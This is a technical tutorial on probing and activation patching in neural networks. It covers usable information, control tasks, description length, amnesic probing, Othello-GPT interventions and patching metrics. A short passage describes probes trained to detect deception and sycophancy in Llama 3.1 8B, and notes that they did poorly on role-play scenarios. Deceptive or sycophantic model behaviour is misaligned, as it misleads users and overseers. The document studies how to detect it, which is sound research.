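A linear probe can use only some of the information in a layer's activations. Suppose the activations (x, y) are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for positive examples, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for negative ones. The two numbers determine the label completely, since it depends on whether their signs match, but no straight line separates the classes. If the next layer has two neurons, $\text{ReLU}(x + y)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x - y)$, the positives become (2, 0) and (0, 2), and both negatives become (0, 0). A probe can then separate the classes by adding the two neurons' outputs and using a threshold of 1. The second layer loses information, since it maps both negatives to the same point, but it makes the classes linearly separable.

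Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a measure that can increase in this way. They first fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules, such as all linear ones. The usable information is the amount by which the activation lowers the best average loss that a rule in the family can reach:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid h)$$

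Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(y)$ is the lowest loss without the activation and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid h)$ is the lowest loss with it. If half of the sentences are in the past tense, guessing gives a loss of one bit per sentence. A linear probe that reduces the loss on new sentences to 0.3 bits has extracted 0.7 bits of usable information. Decryption is an example of creating usable information. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information for someone with unlimited computing power, but predicting anything about the message is much easier from the plain text.

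A probe's score therefore measures how well a particular kind of rule can predict a label from the activations. A linear probe can score low even when the information is present. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out, an activation can contain a great deal of information about a label in a nonlinear form that a restricted rule can't use.

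In a language model, a probe often reads only one token position. The data processing inequality applies to all positions together, but the information at a single position can increase across layers because attention brings it in from earlier tokens.

In *How Much is Left?* (2026), probes estimated how many tokens Qwen3-4B had yet to generate. Their error was high in the early layers, fell mostly in the middle third, and levelled off after that. The current token alone predicted the remaining length poorly, so the later layers must have combined it with other information.

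### Choosing the layer

In ResNet-50, probes worked best on the last block, but they were predicting the same categories the network had learned to output. A language model's final layers prepare the next-token prediction, so other labels may be easier to predict from earlier layers.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested probes at ten depths in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. When the label was whether an answer was true, AUROC was 0.82–0.89 an eighth of the way through the model, 0.96–0.97 near the middle, and 0.94–0.95 seven eighths of the way through. They found similar patterns for the sentiment of reviews and for whether the model could answer a question. From three eighths of the way through onwards, the exact depth mattered little, as AUROC varied by at most 0.04 for any one model and label. Tillman and Mossing got the best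 results in GPT-4o about three quarters of the way through.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared probes for three labels in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. They chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and 20 for whether a situation was high-stakes. They suggest that more complex labels become readable in later layers. The evidence is weak, partly because they used the earliest of the best-scoring layers. Deception probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so layer 12 is where good performance began rather than a clear peak.

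### Choosing the token position

Probes are often trained on the last token's activations because these can contain information from the entire text, but the last word can also dominate them. Marks and Tegmark took activations from the full stop at the end of each statement. When they used the final word instead, the activations sometimes clustered by that word, so that all statements ending in "China" were close together whether true or false.

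Mean pooling averages over all the tokens. For a linear probe, scoring the average activation gives the same number as averaging the tokens' scores. Max pooling keeps only the highest score, so a single unusual token can decide the result.

Whether to probe the last token or average (mean-pool) over tokens depends on where the evidence is. In one example from the sycophancy data that Bajwa and Poesio used, a professor claims that Bishkek is in Germany, and the model replies "I believe the city of Bishkek is in" followed by either "Germany" or "Kyrgyzstan". Only the end of the reply differs, so averaging mixed the informative token with many uninformative ones, and last-token probes did best. In the data on high-stakes situations, the evidence was spread across the conversation. On real conversations that differed from the training data, the best mean-pooled probe reached an AUROC of 0.774,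 compared with 0.687 for the best last-token probe.

Sadeghi and Becker also found that averaging slightly reduced AUROC for truthfulness and made no significant difference for sentiment. Max pooling was worse in all six comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.10. But they fitted the max-pooled probe's weights at the last token, so the result shows only that those weights work poorly on other tokens. A probe trained for every position might do better.

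A researcher can also add a question to the end of each passage and probe the last token of the longer text. Tillman and Mossing did this with questions such as whether the passage contained violence, and it improved the probes most when there were few training examples. But it requires running the model again on a different input, so the probe no longer reads the activations that produced the model's original answer.

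### More dimensions than examples

Activations often have more numbers than the researcher has examples. Sadeghi and Becker, for instance, fitted their sentiment probes to 1,000 reviews, with several thousand numbers for each. With so few examples, a linear probe can fit almost any labels, including random ones. In a plane, a straight line can separate any three points correctly, however they are labeled, unless the points lie on one line. Similarly, a probe with GPT-2's 768 numbers can fit 769 typical points perfectly. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the probe will work on new sentences.

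One remedy is to use fewer numbers. Alain and Bengio kept a random 1,000 from each point they probed in the image network Inception v3, including one point that had 426,320. Another remedy is to strengthen the penalty on large weights, which is the most common form of regularisation. Tillman and Mossing got their best results with a penalty 1,000 times as strong as their software's default. Penalising the squares of the weights worked about as well as penalising their absolute values. More examples also helped, and with enough of them, probes outperformed asking the model for its verdict.

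Regularisation also connects the difference of means to probes that pay attention to how each class is spread out. In the two-dimensional example, the points within each class differ only along the direction (1, −1). A probe can reduce the effect of this variation by using the weights

$$w_\lambda = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records the spread within the classes, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A very large $\lambda$ gives the difference of means again. A small one makes the probe rely mostly on directions in which each class varies little. If $\lambda$ equals the average variance per dimension, which is 2 here, the weights become proportional to (4, 5). The positives then score 17 and 19 and the negatives 5 and 3, so each class is much more tightly grouped relative to the gap between them. The new sentence scores 10.5, just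 below the threshold of 11.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this adjustment in real models. Across the two labels and three models, the AUROC was 0.96–0.98 with $\lambda$ near the average variance, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the plain difference of means.

The adjusted probe is fitted to the spread of one dataset, and other datasets may have a different spread. Marks and Tegmark therefore applied such a correction only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements. On other datasets, their uncorrected probes did about as well as logistic regression in the larger models they tested. They also argue that the direction logistic regression finds can differ from the direction in which the model represents truth, because logistic regression compensates for other features that overlap with the truth direction. So the weights that classify best may not match how the model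 represents the label.

### Linear or nonlinear probes

A probe can also be a small neural network, or MLP. An MLP probe can use information that a linear probe misses, but its loss is not convex, so different starting weights may lead to different probes. Chen and colleagues tried an MLP probe with a hidden layer of 100 neurons and found that it was more accurate than a linear probe at many of the early layers. This fits the idea that early layers already contain the information and later layers make it linearly accessible.

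However, an MLP probe can do some of the processing itself. In the example with matching signs, a probe with two hidden neurons could compute the same ReLUs as the model's next layer. Its high score would show that the label can be computed from the activation, but not that the model had already computed it. Linear probes can have a milder version of this problem, which researchers test for with control tasks.

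### How high is a high score?

A probe's score can depend on the data used to test it. Bajwa and Poesio trained deception probes on sentences that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. Three of their five probes had a perfect AUROC on new examples of the same kind. On role-playing scenarios, where the answer itself was either honest or deceptive, the best probe reached only 0.706.

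Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well simple features of the input already predict the label, and the ceiling is how well the full input could predict it. The useful figure is how far the probe gets from one to the other:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg tested this on small transformers that combined the results of several studies into one estimate. To do this well, a model has to infer how much the true effects differ between studies, because its input doesn't include that information. The probes predicted the total statistical weight of the studies, which depends on these differences. Garg scored the probes by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the total weight that their predictions accounted for.

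On a different kind of data from the training set, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The drop reflected the new data rather than a worse representation in the model. The new data contained less information about the hidden variation, which lowered the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between the floor and the ceiling on the original data and 82% on the new data.

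In this experiment, Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. For ordinary text, researchers have to estimate them, and the estimates depend on which features they count as simple. Garg also revisited four well-known studies that used probes to argue that language models represent geography, the state of a board game, truth and the demographics of their users. Some of the claims held up against a floor based on the text alone, but the text largely explained others.

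## Does an accurate probe show that the model uses the information?

An accurate probe shows only that the activations predict the label. Suppose the past-tense probe classifies 95% of new sentences correctly. The model may encode tense and use it, for instance to choose the form of the next verb, or it may encode tense without any later step depending on it. The probe could also be relying on something other than tense, such as the identity of each word, having memorised which ones are past-tense verbs, or a cue such as "yesterday".

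Researchers can test for memorisation and cues by comparing the probe with suitable baselines. They have to intervene on the activations to find out whether the model uses what it encodes, because a probe only reads activations and can't show what the model would have done with different ones. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's promises and shortcomings. Most of the tests below date from 2019 to 2023 and were run on models that are small by today's standards, but they work on any model whose activations a researcher can access.

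### Random labels for each word

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, for the part of speech of each word in about 40,000 sentences. Each word had one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

In the control task, each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. If "run" gets the adjective tag, it is tagged as an adjective in every sentence. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones.

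| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but it memorised far more, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten neurons made it more selective and reduced its accuracy hardly at all. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, was the usual way to limit such probes, but it didn't reliably make them more selective.

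ELMo's layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe predict their tags. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3%, nearly as high as the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Accuracy alone might therefore suggest that training added almost no information about parts of speech to the second layer.

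Researchers still use this control. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech probes, which could otherwise score well by learning that "walk" is usually a verb.

A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the property itself, because random labels are unrelated to both the property and its cues. For example, a tense probe that relied on "yesterday" would do well on real labels and badly on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, therefore claims too much when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations really do encode the property.

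Low selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model through a prompt. The method scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points less than on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task can only come from the probe. If that were so, the probe should do equally well on any activations, but its success also depends on how easily it can identify the word from them.

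### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to restricting probes at all. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information $I(T; R)$ between a label $T$ and an activation $R$, which is the uncertainty about the label, $H(T)$, minus what remains of it once the activation is known. Nobody can calculate the remaining uncertainty directly, but a probe's average loss, $H_q(T \mid R)$, is never below it. Each probe therefore gives a lower bound:

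$$I(T; R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A smaller loss brings the bound closer to the true value, so the best probe is the one that predicts best, however complex it is. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the activations encode the label or the probe learned the task, because the probe can learn it only from information in the activations. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorisation, because it is part of knowing a language.

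By the data processing inequality, a model's activations can't contain more information about a label than the sentence does. If every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information as the sentence. By this argument, a perfect probe would tell us only about the language, not the model.

Their experiments compared BERT, a 2018 transformer that predicts missing words, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In theory BERT can't do worse, because its activations also identify the word, but a probe with limited training data may not extract all the information.

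That result suggests the best reply, which is that the layers that read an activation are also limited, so it matters how easily they can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as another interpretation of probing and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Xu and colleagues' usable information, described in the previous section, is one candidate.

### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

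Another measure is description length. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.0145 bits when $p$ is 0.99.

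Bob needs the probe too, and its cost has to count. In the online version of the method, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to send the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With $K$ possible labels, $m$ batches and $n_1$ labels in the first batch, the total is

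$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{m} \; \sum_{j \in \text{batch } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

Here $q_{b-1}(y_j \mid h_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the batches before $b$ assigns to the correct label $y_j$ given the activation $h_j$. A probe that needs only a few examples can encode the labels in most batches with a short code, while one that has to memorise each word separately needs long codes for more of the batches.

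Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo using an MLP with two hidden layers. Without any probe, sending the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Bits, real tags | Bits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
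| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the word vectors, eight of the ten probe designs were more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This makes sense, because the word alone determines its random tag, whereas its real tag can depend on the sentence. But the real tags had the shorter description in all ten. Accuracy on random tags also fell from layer to layer, which supports the point in *Probing via Prompting* that control scores depend on the activations as well as the probe.

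A second version of the method sends the probe's weights explicitly and removes neurons that take more bits to send than they save. On the word vectors, it left 33 and 49 neurons in the two hidden layers for real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for random tags.

Description length also separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. On another part-of-speech dataset, probes were 97.8% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% accurate on a version with random weights above the word vectors, but sending the labels took 53% more bits with the random version.

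### Properties the model never needed

A probe can easily extract a property that is irrelevant to what the model does. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models on tasks that couldn't require a given property and showing that probes could still extract it.

The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers trained one group of models only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was the same in every example, so it couldn't help with the decision. A second group trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Probes then predicted the tense of new sentences, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

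The study covered four model designs and three properties: tense, whether the subject was singular or plural, and whether the object was singular or plural. For one type of recurrent network, the probe for tense scored 82.8% on the models that did not need tense and 82.9% on the others. Across all the designs and properties, training on ordinary data raised the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points.

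Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When the models started from random word vectors instead, tense accuracy dropped to between 61% and 64%, which was still above chance and still about the same in both groups.

They also built an artificial task in which a model compared the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, where it was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance, though less reliably in smaller models. Networks with spare capacity may keep information because training doesn't push them to discard it.

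### Amnesic probing

If a model uses a property, removing that property from the activations should damage the model's performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. Unlike probing, their method overwrites activations, which changes the model's output.

To remove what a probe with weights $w$ can read, the method subtracts the part of the activation that lies along $w$:

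$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

The probe's weighted sum is then zero for every input. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, $w$ was (1, 2). The positives (3, 1) and (1, 3) become (2, −1) and (−0.4, 0.2). The negatives (2, −1) and (0, 1) end up at the same two points, so no probe of any kind can separate the classes.

Removing the information from real activations usually takes many rounds. The researchers trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations, just before it predicts words, removed the probe's directions, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy.

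| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
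| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing the directions that encode part of speech damaged BERT's word predictions much more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that the predictions depend on the part-of-speech directions. The start and end of phrases were also easy to predict from the activations, but removing that information did not make the word predictions worse. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removal (0.085), although six properties is a small sample.

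Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations matter, but the evidence for this is weak. The procedure removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing random directions reduced accuracy almost as much. When they gave BERT back the correct relations and retrained its final step, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure must have removed other information too. When they did the same for the 12 parts of speech, accuracy recovered fully.

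"Unused" also applies only in a narrow sense. In the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases start and end lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points, respectively, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. Earlier layers might use phrase boundaries more, and nonlinear information about a property can remain after all the linear information is removed.

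### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

A more demanding test is to edit the activations so that a probe reads a particular new value, then check whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this in *Emergent World Representations* with a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line.

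The model, Othello-GPT, was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The games were given only as lists of squares, without a board or the rules, yet the model's top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of 0.02%.

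The researchers trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. An MLP probe's error fell to 1.7% in the seventh of eight layers, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that such a probe itself computed the board. The probe couldn't do this from just any activations, since its error was high on the untrained network, but it could have finished a calculation that the trained model had only begun.

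Li and colleagues followed Belinkov's recommendation to check probes with interventions. They chose a square and adjusted the activation at the latest move until the probe predicted a different disc there. They repeated this in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore the old board from unedited activations. They then compared the edited board's $N$ legal moves with the model's top $N$ predictions and counted wrong and missing moves. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce.

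Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. When the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, the linear probes' accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. A disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the current player and which colour that player has. A linear probe can't combine two facts in this way, as in the earlier example where the label depended on whether two signs matched.

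With linear probes, the edit became a single addition. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_{\text{mine}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as far as with the earlier method. The result largely answers the worry that the probe computed the board, and it shows that the model's moves depend on these directions.

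Even so, the model may not rely only on its representation of the board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model seems to use both the board and a simpler rule.

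*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that editing a single layer of Othello-GPT had some effect, and compares the activations to scratch paper on which several layers build up the board while also using it. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied models trained on two versions of Othello with different rules. Editing one version's board with directions from the other version's probe worked nearly as well as using the correct probe, even when the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the probe has found the exact direction the model uses. Like patching, edits can also create off-distribution activations.

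### Shortcut tests on larger models

Assigning each word a random label doesn't detect shortcuts, so researchers design controls around the cue they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes read activations from a model's written reasoning and predict whether patching them into another run will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by estimating each activation's position.

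One control assigns a single random label to all activations at the same position, so a probe can learn the labels only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between activation and label. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases at the layers the paper focuses on. The average advantage in AUROC was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so position explains only part of the probes' performance.

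Another approach is to test the probe on text where the cue is absent or different. Tillman and Mossing did this with their GPT-4o probes for harassment and violence. They split the passages into English and non-English, and separately into conversations and other text, then tested how well probes trained on one group worked on the other. A probe that had learned English insults instead of harassment should do badly on the non-English passages. The test would miss a cue that appears in both groups.

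Garg's floor, the score that simple features of the input can reach on their own, covers cues that a researcher can name. Choosing those features takes some judgement. Where the research question doesn't settle the choice, Garg recommends a series of floors, each using more of the input than the last. Researchers should choose the floors without looking at the probe's score. None of these shortcut tests shows whether the model uses the information.

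### What a probe paper should report

A paper should always describe the kind of probe, its size and penalty, the number of training examples, and how the authors chose the layer and kept related examples out of the test set. It should also state the number format and batch size. If it claims that a probe is stable across such settings, it needs to count the individual predictions that change, because Khatri found that changes in accuracy understated that count by a factor of two to nine.

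To show that a probe learned the task itself or relied on a cue, a paper should report at least one of these:

- accuracy on random labels close to the accuracy on real ones, with the same probe and training data
- an equally good score from the suspected cue alone, or from an untrained network
- a score that falls to chance when the test set no longer contains the cue

To show that the model encodes the label, whether or not it uses it:

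- selectivity or description length, compared with an untrained network
- the score that simple features of the input reach
- results on data where the suspected cues are absent or reversed

Researchers who claim that the model does not use the encoded label also need to show that intervening on the label leaves the model's output unchanged. They should show that the intervention worked by training new probes, including nonlinear ones, on the edited activations, and they should name the layer and task they tested.

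To show that the model uses the label:

- the change in the model's own output after removing or editing the label, compared with random edits of the same size
- for edits to a chosen value, how often the output matches that value
- the effect on other properties and on unrelated tasks, in case the edit removed more than the label
- the layers and positions edited, and how strongly

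## How does activation patching work?

Researchers edited BERT and Othello-GPT by overwriting activations with values they had calculated using a probe. Activation patching instead uses values that the model computed on another prompt, so it doesn't need a probe.

### Two prompts, three runs

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A model that has learned where both landmarks are should continue the first with "Rome" and the second with "Paris". The prompts differ only in the landmark.

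Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model processes the landmark. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save its activations. This is the clean run, which shows the behaviour under study (answering "Rome").
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and record the logits. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run the Louvre prompt again with a hook that replaces one activation, such as the output of one MLP at the last token, with the activation saved from the same place in the clean run. This is the patched run.
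4. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" across the three runs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other layers and positions of interest.

The patched run is identical to the corrupted run up to the patch. Every later layer that receives the patched activation then computes from the new value. If the model now favours "Rome" even though its input still mentions the Louvre, the patched activation carried information about the landmark and later layers used it.

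The positions in the two prompts have to correspond. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) therefore swaps words only for others with the same number of tokens. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library for reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. The data consist of pairs of answers in which people have marked one as better, so each pair provides a clean and a corrupted input. Since the two answers usually differ in length, the library copies activations only at positions that both texts have.

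### The normalised effect

Researchers usually measure the result by the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Writing this as LD, the normalised effect of a patch is

$$E = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, then

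$$E = \frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75$$

The patch restored three quarters of the gap between the two original runs. A patch with no effect gives 0, and one that fully restores the clean logit difference gives 1. Values can also fall outside this range. A negative value means the patch pushed the model further towards "Paris".

The formula works only if the denominator is positive and not too small (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). If the clean and corrupted logit differences were 0.3 and 0.1, the denominator would be 0.2, and a patch that added only 0.4 would score 2. One remedy is to leave out such prompt pairs. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) did this in a patching experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and kept 229 of 256 pairs for one of its tasks. Another is to divide the average effect by the average denominator, so that a single pair with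 a tiny denominator can't dominate the result.

### Why probability and accuracy can mislead

The logit difference suits transformers because the residual stream is a sum. A component adds about the same amount to the logit difference whatever the other components contribute, apart from the effect of layer normalisation. Probabilities don't add up in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda note that raising a logit by 2 can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

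The table shows three measures for the Colosseum example. For simplicity, "Rome" and "Paris" are treated as the only possible tokens. The clean and corrupted logit differences are still 4 and −2, and each column gives the patch's effect as a fraction of the gap between those two runs.

| Logit difference in the patched run | Effect in logit difference | Effect in probability of "Rome" | Effect in accuracy |
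|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1 |

Accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 when "Rome" becomes more likely than "Paris". If several components each restore part of the answer, accuracy may show no effect for most of them and a full effect for the one that happens to cross the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous measures when searching for components. Accuracy can still be useful for checking a finished explanation, where what matters is whether the model gets the answer right.

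Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda patched attention heads in GPT-2 on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". In the corrupted runs, the probability of "Mary" averaged 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean effect, which for a harmful head meant below −0.027. One head that earlier work had identified as harmful had an effect of −0.022, so they missed it. They did detect it when they measured the logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

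The logit difference has a weakness too. The corrupted run favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only breaks the model can look helpful. If a patch made the model give "Rome" and "Paris" equal logits, the logit difference would be 0 and the normalised effect 0.33. Checking the two logits separately shows whether "Rome" rose or "Paris" fell.

Researchers can also compare the model's full output distributions, or measure something inside the model, such as a head's attention to a name or a probe's score. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures, since this takes little extra work once the runs are done. When the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

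### Denoising and noising

Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the behaviour needs the activation that was replaced. In the example, noising would mean running the Colosseum prompt with an activation from the Louvre prompt and checking whether the model stops answering "Rome".

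For noising, a natural score is the share of the gap that the patch destroys:

$$E_{\text{noising}} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If noising lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, the score is 3/6, or 0.5.

Patching in the two directions can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a circuit of three components, A, B and C, where only C connects to the output. Each component is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In an AND circuit, C is 1 only if both A and B are 1, while in an OR circuit, C is 1 if at least one of them is.

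| Circuit | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | A = 1, B = 0, so C stays 0 and nothing changes | A = 0, B = 1, so C becomes 0 and the behaviour breaks |
| C = A OR B | A = 1, B = 0, so C becomes 1 and the behaviour returns | A = 0, B = 1, so C stays 1 and nothing changes |

The results for B are the same, and patching C always has an effect. Denoising one component at a time would therefore miss A and B in the AND circuit, while noising one at a time would miss them in the OR circuit. Patching A and B together would reveal them in both circuits.

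Transformers can contain both AND and OR circuits. An attention head that relies on the output of an earlier head can behave like an AND circuit, while backup heads, which take over when another head fails, behave like an OR circuit. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) patched information about demographic groups in Mistral 7B one layer at a time. It acknowledges that copies of the information in other layers might explain a lack of effect.

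Heimersheim and Nanda also work through an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that the model needs the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel", but the second word is still random, so the neuron doesn't respond. Restoring the neuron's value is enough because it comes from a run where everything before the neuron was clean. A successful denoising patch in a late layer is therefore weak evidence of how many earlier components contributed.

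### Choosing the pair, and how patching differs from ablation

Patching can reveal only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. With the Colosseum and the Louvre, these are components that respond to the landmark. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, both prompts name the Colosseum, but one asks for its city and the other for its country. Patching between these two locates the components that determine which fact the model recalls. Using an Italian version of the prompt would help locate where the model represents the language. Patching won't reveal a component that does the same thing on both prompts, such as one that raises the logits of all place names, even if that component is important.

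Ablation needs only one prompt because it replaces an activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. It is useful when no suitable second prompt exists, but it removes several kinds of information at once. An activation in the Colosseum run might encode the landmark, the language and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Ablating it would remove all three, and losing any of them could damage the answer.

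Zero also has no special meaning for most activations. Suppose a neuron has a value of 10 on every prompt and later layers rely on that constant. Setting it to zero may ruin the answer, even though the neuron carries no information about the prompt. Patching and mean ablation would both replace 10 with 10, changing nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, but they generally recommend patching. Besides isolating one difference, patching tends to produce fewer off-distribution activations.

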